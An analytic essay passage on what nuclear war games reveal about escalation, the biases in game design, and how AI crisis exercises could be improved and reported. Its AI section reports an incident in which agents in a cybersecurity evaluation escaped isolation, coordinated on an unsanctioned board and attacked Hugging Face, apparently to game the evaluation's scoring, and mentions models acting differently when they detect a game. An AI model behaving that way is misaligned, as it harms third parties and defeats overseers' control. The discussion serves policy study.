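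The older games provide almost no evidence about stopping once nuclear weapons have been used, since players crossed the nuclear threshold in only two of Pauly's 26 games. Later designers often avoided the question. According to Matthew Cancian, most games before the 2024 Taiwan series either ended when somebody used a nuclear weapon or explored the results of a strike scripted by the organisers.

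A game with a scripted nuclear strike can still help researchers study whether escalation stops afterwards. CNAS's *Over the Brink* (2024) describes two exercises about a war over Taiwan in its second month, with China slightly ahead in one and slightly behind in the other. In both, the organisers had China hit several American military targets with nuclear weapons at the end of the first move, then let the teams play freely for two or three turns. The researchers concluded that the two sides might keep exchanging tactical nuclear strikes without reaching general nuclear war, partly because a war among islands and ships calls for fewer nuclear weapons than a war in central Europe would have.

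That is a very different lesson from the one people took from Proud Prophet, but two or three turns may have been too few. By one account, the exchange of nuclear artillery in Proud Prophet also seemed stable for a while, and the war took about a week to become general.

Whether the players chose the first strike also matters. A team that decides to fire is usually desperate, and the cause of its desperation remains after the strike. Games in which players make that choice may therefore make stopping look harder than it would be after an accident, or after a strike by a government that still had other options. Organisers could test this by scripting the same first strike in many runs and randomly varying whether the side that fires is winning or losing.

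Much of the remaining contrast between the games comes from their design. The players in Schelling's Berlin games apparently never had an army in danger. In Proud Prophet, the organisers needed a war, and the Blue team's strategy ended in general nuclear response.

The side that used nuclear weapons first was losing, or thought it was, in the BETA game that Pauly recounts, Proud Prophet, the Heritage Foundation's exercise and all eight Taiwan runs with nuclear strikes. Different organisers ran these games decades apart, with different rules and enemies, so their agreement is stronger evidence than the agreement between RAND's three European crises. But losing was not enough by itself, since Blue was in a bad position in SIGMA I-64 and still saw no military need for nuclear weapons.

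There is also historical evidence on how hard it is to start a nuclear war. Michaels (2024), in *Politically unthinkable?*, argues that nuclear strategists do have history to study. He suggests they examine wars and crises that involved a nuclear state and ask why no leader used the weapons. He names thirteen examples, from the Berlin blockade to the war in Ukraine, and thinks the Cuban missile crisis came closest. (Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war in that crisis at between one in three and even.) By the method used for the Taiwan runs, thirteen crises without nuclear use are compatible with a risk of up to about 23 per cent in each. The historical record therefore supports the view that nuclear war is hard to start, but too weakly to rely on safely.

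No such list exists for what happens after the first shot. Lawyers, Guns & Money argues that a war with limited nuclear use has no natural point at which escalation could stop. This may be right, but the argument is about incentives, and the few games that could test it differ in their results.

### Four sources of distortion

Michaels mainly objects to scenarios that leave out politics. People write nuclear scenarios to work out what to do after a leader has decided to fire, so they assume the decision without explaining it. One of his examples comes from General Khalid Kidwai, the former head of the organisation that plans Pakistan's nuclear forces. In 2015 Kidwai justified short-range nuclear weapons with a scenario in which India attacks with eight or nine armoured brigades. Michaels asks why Pakistan would not use its large conventional army first, and why India would want to invade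 a hostile country of 240 million people. A game whose organisers skip both questions will probably overstate the risk of nuclear use.

CSIS's *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI* describes the same tendency in games generally. Designers choose the worst terrain and the most frightening enemy they can justify, until "all roads lead to war". The paper recommends writing several scenarios with different routes into the crisis. Games have long neglected politics. Brewer reported that only one of the 132 models, simulations and games in the Pentagon's active inventory at the end of 1971 had international relations as its main purpose. Leaving politics out can be legitimate, as it was when Cancian and colleagues wanted to isolate the military pressures, provided nobody then treats the results as probabilities.

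Control teams can also distort a game. In earlier games they invented an ally's silence, carried out a strike that Red later called a bluff, and wrote an update in which bombing had failed. Sponsors can steer a game earlier and less visibly. Officials and contractors told GAO that any game can, to some degree, be designed to reach a foregone conclusion. Organisers inside the Pentagon may want to spare a sponsor embarrassment, and contractors have a financial reason to please one. Staff at one military command suspected that an aerospace company had used a game to promote systems it was selling. Some organisers have protection against such pressure. Federally funded research centres can refuse work that would compromise their objectivity, and the Naval War College's gamers do not report to the people who commission their games.

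Brewer suspected that many models and games were produced after the decisions they were supposed to inform. He cited the work of Japan's Total War Research Institute before Pearl Harbor as an example of a game used for advocacy. Organisers can also tilt a game towards their own views without acting in bad faith. Keay and Peters, whose institute favours a larger arsenal, concluded from the Heritage exercise that America's early reluctance to risk escalation had been counterproductive. But the organisers had started the exercise with severe American shortages, so fighting on without nuclear weapons was always likely to look like a mistake.

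Blue's beliefs also shape how the red team plays. In 2022, CNAS held two exercises that differed mainly in the size and make-up of China's arsenal. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Wargame Report*, blue players had trouble believing that Red would cross the nuclear threshold. Red players were willing to consider it because they did not think Blue would respond with a nuclear weapon, but they hesitated to depart from China's known posture. People from the same professional world thus formed different expectations when placed on different teams, which is what Schelling valued in games. Neither expectation is evidence of what Beijing believes. Matthew Cancian says that members of the US intelligence community played China in the CSIS and MIT games. This is an improvement if American intelligence understands Beijing, but otherwise it brings mistakes into the game with more authority.

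Finally, games with dramatic outcomes get more publicity than dull ones. Suppose four out of twenty games end in nuclear war. If reporters write about all four but only a quarter of the rest, the public hears of eight games, half of which ended in nuclear war, although the true rate is 20 per cent. A government can bias the record in the other direction by keeping an alarming result secret. The Pentagon has a central repository of war games that could help its own staff correct for both biases, but GAO found that organisations do not have to contribute to it. This is a pity, because organisations do look at each other's games. Staff who ran the programme reported through the Modern War Institute at West Point that 73 per cent of the views they counted came from organisations that had not organised the game in question.

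### How far one run should change a belief

Most of these distortions make a game more likely to escalate when a real crisis would not. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence, shows roughly how much this matters.

Suppose a planner thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a certain plan would lead to nuclear escalation in a real crisis, and tries it out in a war game. If the plan is dangerous, the game escalates 90 per cent of the time. If the plan is safe, the game still escalates 60 per cent of the time, because the scenario is tense, the control team wants something to happen and nobody can get hurt. The planner runs the game once and it escalates. The probability that the plan is dangerous is now:

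(0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.9) = 0.09 / 0.63 ≈ 0.14

Out of 1,000 such plans, 100 would be dangerous, and 90 of those would escalate in the game. But 540 of the 900 safe plans would escalate too. If a plan escalates in the game, the planner's estimate of the probability that it is dangerous should therefore rise only from 10 per cent to about 14 per cent.

A quiet run would have changed the estimate more. Safe plans stay quiet in 40 per cent of runs and dangerous ones in 10 per cent, so the estimated chance that the plan was dangerous would have fallen from 10 per cent to just under 3 per cent. When a game tends to produce trouble, restraint is more informative than trouble. The restraint in DETEX is therefore strong evidence, because its designers had tried to tempt the players.

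How much more runs help depends on whether they are independent. If they were, five escalating runs would raise the estimate to about 46 per cent. But the fault may lie in the design, which every run shares. If there were a 60 per cent chance that the design makes a safe plan escalate every time, and a 90 per cent chance that it does the same to a dangerous one, fifty escalating runs would be no more informative than one, and the estimate would stay at 14 per cent. Real games fall somewhere between these cases. Improving the design helps more than repeating the game. If only 10 per cent of safe plans escalated in the game, a single escalating run would raise the estimate to 50 per cent.

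The numbers are invented, and nobody can measure the real ones for nuclear games, since that would require knowing how similar plans had turned out in real nuclear crises. A small change in the estimate also doesn't mean that the planner should do nothing. A plan with a 10 per cent chance of causing a nuclear war already needed to be reconsidered, and a game may finally prompt somebody to do so.

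### What is worse and what is better about AI exercises

Organisers of AI exercises have all these problems and some of their own. Schelling's players knew what a hydrogen bomb did, roughly how many troops were in Berlin and who could order them to move. Red was a government with a history, and specialists had studied it for years. In an AI exercise, the designers make up the AI's goals and capabilities, and often how fast it improves.

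AI exercise designers also have to guess which actors will matter, and so far their guesses have differed considerably. The players' options are just as unsettled. Players acting as a cabinet can agree to isolate a data centre when none of them knows who has the authority to do it or whether it would help.

On the other hand, AI has already caused real incidents against which organisers can check some of their assumptions. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), by the evaluator METR, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation's scoring worked.

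Robot Insurgency, which RAND had published the year before, rightly took seriously the possibility of many agents attacking computer systems without orders from anyone. But the agents in its scenario gave players no clue to their motives, whereas METR could examine the real agents' reasoning. A designer revising the scenario now might give the AI an aim as petty as a test score, let players see part of a record of its reasoning, and make them bargain with the developer for the rest.

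This check has limits. An agent in a cybersecurity evaluation may be more willing to hack than one doing office work, and an attack on one company's platform is a poor guide to how a cabinet would behave in a national emergency. Incidents that become public are also a selected sample, as famous war games are.

### AI exercises, use by use

As forecasts, AI exercises deserve even less trust than nuclear games, because the behaviour and pace of AI are inputs to the game. Brewer proposed comparing the play in old games with later events to find out which assumptions had been wrong. Nuclear strategists can do that only for the part of a crisis before the first shot. Organisers of AI exercises could improve their forecasts by writing down what they expect of the next serious incident, such as whether the developer will notice it first and how long investigators will need to trace it, and scoring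 their predictions afterwards. A good record on moderate incidents would give only weak support to their assumptions about a catastrophe, just as the peaceful end of the Cuban missile crisis is little guide to what would follow a nuclear strike.

The exercises are much better at finding flaws in plans, because a gap between two ministries' duties, for example, does not depend on how the AI behaves. But an unadjudicated exercise, in which nobody rules on the results of the players' actions, cannot show that a plan would work. An article in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, recommends adjudicated games over unadjudicated tabletop exercises, and series of games over single events. RAND runs its AI exercises in series but, as far as its reports show, does not adjudicate them.

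Real incidents could supply some of the missing rulings. Organisers could rebuild the Hugging Face break-in under different names and give the players each piece of information at the point when the real investigators got it. They could then compare the players' decisions with what turned out to be true. Players who recognised the case would have to sit out, and the answers would apply only to similar attacks. Even so, nuclear strategists have never had real events to check their games against for the stage after the first strike.

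An invented AI is acceptable in research on how officials decide, as long as every group faces the same one. But few organisers have designed their exercises for research. *Experimental Wargaming with SIGNAL* (Letchford, Epifanovskaya and colleagues, 2022) sets out five requirements for an experimental game: organisers should assign players to conditions at random, be able to repeat the game exactly, change one thing at a time, record what players do with as little interpretation as possible, and avoid nudging them towards an answer. The paper cites an International Institute for Strategic Studies tabletop exercise on an AI arms race as an example of the more usual kind, which organisers build for exploration and seldom repeat exactly. RAND, with hundreds of runs, could largely meet these requirements with little extra work, for instance by randomising what players learn early on about who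 is responsible.

War games may not always need professional players to produce valid findings. Mandel (1977) reached this conclusion in *Political Gaming and Foreign Policy Making during Crises*, after Yale students replayed a CIA game about islands disputed between China and Vietnam and the results were similar for expert and non-expert players. Pauly, by contrast, found officials much more cautious than students. Both may be right, because Mandel studied how players make decisions and see the other side, while Pauly studied whether they would use nuclear weapons. Students could argue like officials and still be more willing to use those weapons. A researcher interested in how groups interpret an ambiguous AI incident could reasonably begin with students, but one who wants to know when a cabinet would shut down a national network should not rely on them.

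A current AI model could also play the role of the AI. Panda and Reddie's objection to games between language models has less force here, because the organisers partly want data about models. The moves would at least come from a real system rather than a person imagining one. But the model might behave differently because it detected that it was in a game, and its successor might behave differently again.

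A teaching game can be useful without being accurate in every detail, and Brewer thought nobody should judge one as harshly as an experiment. Mandel concluded that political gaming improves decision-making in crises, based on records from RAND and MIT, the Yale games and his own experience directing two games at the CIA. But he measured changes from one period of a game to the next, so it is not clear that the improvement would last until a real crisis.

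An AI exercise can teach officials whom to telephone and what to ask a developer. If every session ends in catastrophe, it can also teach them to expect one. Officials ought to practise recognising false alarms as well as responding to disasters, so organisers could let some sessions end without a catastrophe, with an alarming signal that turns out to be a software fault or a developer who contains the agents within the hour.

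### What organisers should report

The Pentagon's experience shows the risk of leaving reporting standards until later. After a public dispute over antiballistic missiles, the Operations Research Society of America published guidelines for reporting studies, and GAO urged the Pentagon to adopt similar ones in an early review. In 2023 GAO made ten recommendations on war gaming, including one for requirements or standards for reporting data from games. The Pentagon agreed with them, but GAO lists seven as open, including the one on reporting, and had received no update on that recommendation by December 2025. CSIS complains that a typical report gives the rules and a turn-by-turn story but very little about methods.

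Organisers of AI exercises could do better from the start. If they want to draw conclusions for policy, their reports should include:

1. The purpose of the exercise, in words written before play, and the names of the sponsor and organisers, with anything they sell or campaign for that the result could affect.
2. The complete scenario and briefings, marking every event that the players could not have prevented, including any that the control team added during play.
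3. The basis of each ruling, whether a fixed rule, a dice roll, data or somebody's opinion. GAO's *Models, Data, and War* stressed how much it matters to decision-makers whether an analysis rests on scientific fact or on judgement expressed in numbers. Organisers of an AI exercise should tie each of the AI's abilities to a named test or incident, or else call it an assumption.
4. The players' backgrounds, team by team and run by run, including who played the adversary or the AI and who had played before.
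5. Every run, including trials and abandoned ones, and every change between runs. Organisers should announce a series in advance, so that outsiders can tell whether any runs are missing.
6. What each team did and the reasons it gave at the time, including minority views, in a separate section from the analysts' conclusions.
7. The kind of claim that each conclusion makes (a flaw in a plan, a difference between conditions, a forecast) and the evidence for it from outside the game. Becca Wasser, who headed CNAS's gaming lab, made a similar point to Gordon (2023), in *Pentagon Needs to Do Better Job of Tracking Wargames, Report Finds*, when she recommended always pairing game results with additional research.
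8. At least one dated prediction that later events could prove wrong, and a follow-up a year later on whether it was wrong and whether anyone changed a plan because of the exercise.

Secrecy will prevent some of this, but perhaps less than organisers expect. Ludvik notes that the secrets in the files of the old Pentagon games were mostly real data, such as the capabilities of weapons, rather than what the players said and decided. Proud Prophet is an unfortunate exception, because its course of play is blacked out. An AI company could likewise withhold the weaknesses of its models and publish the players' decisions. Legislators could insist on seeing at least those decisions before they act on what the company says it learned.
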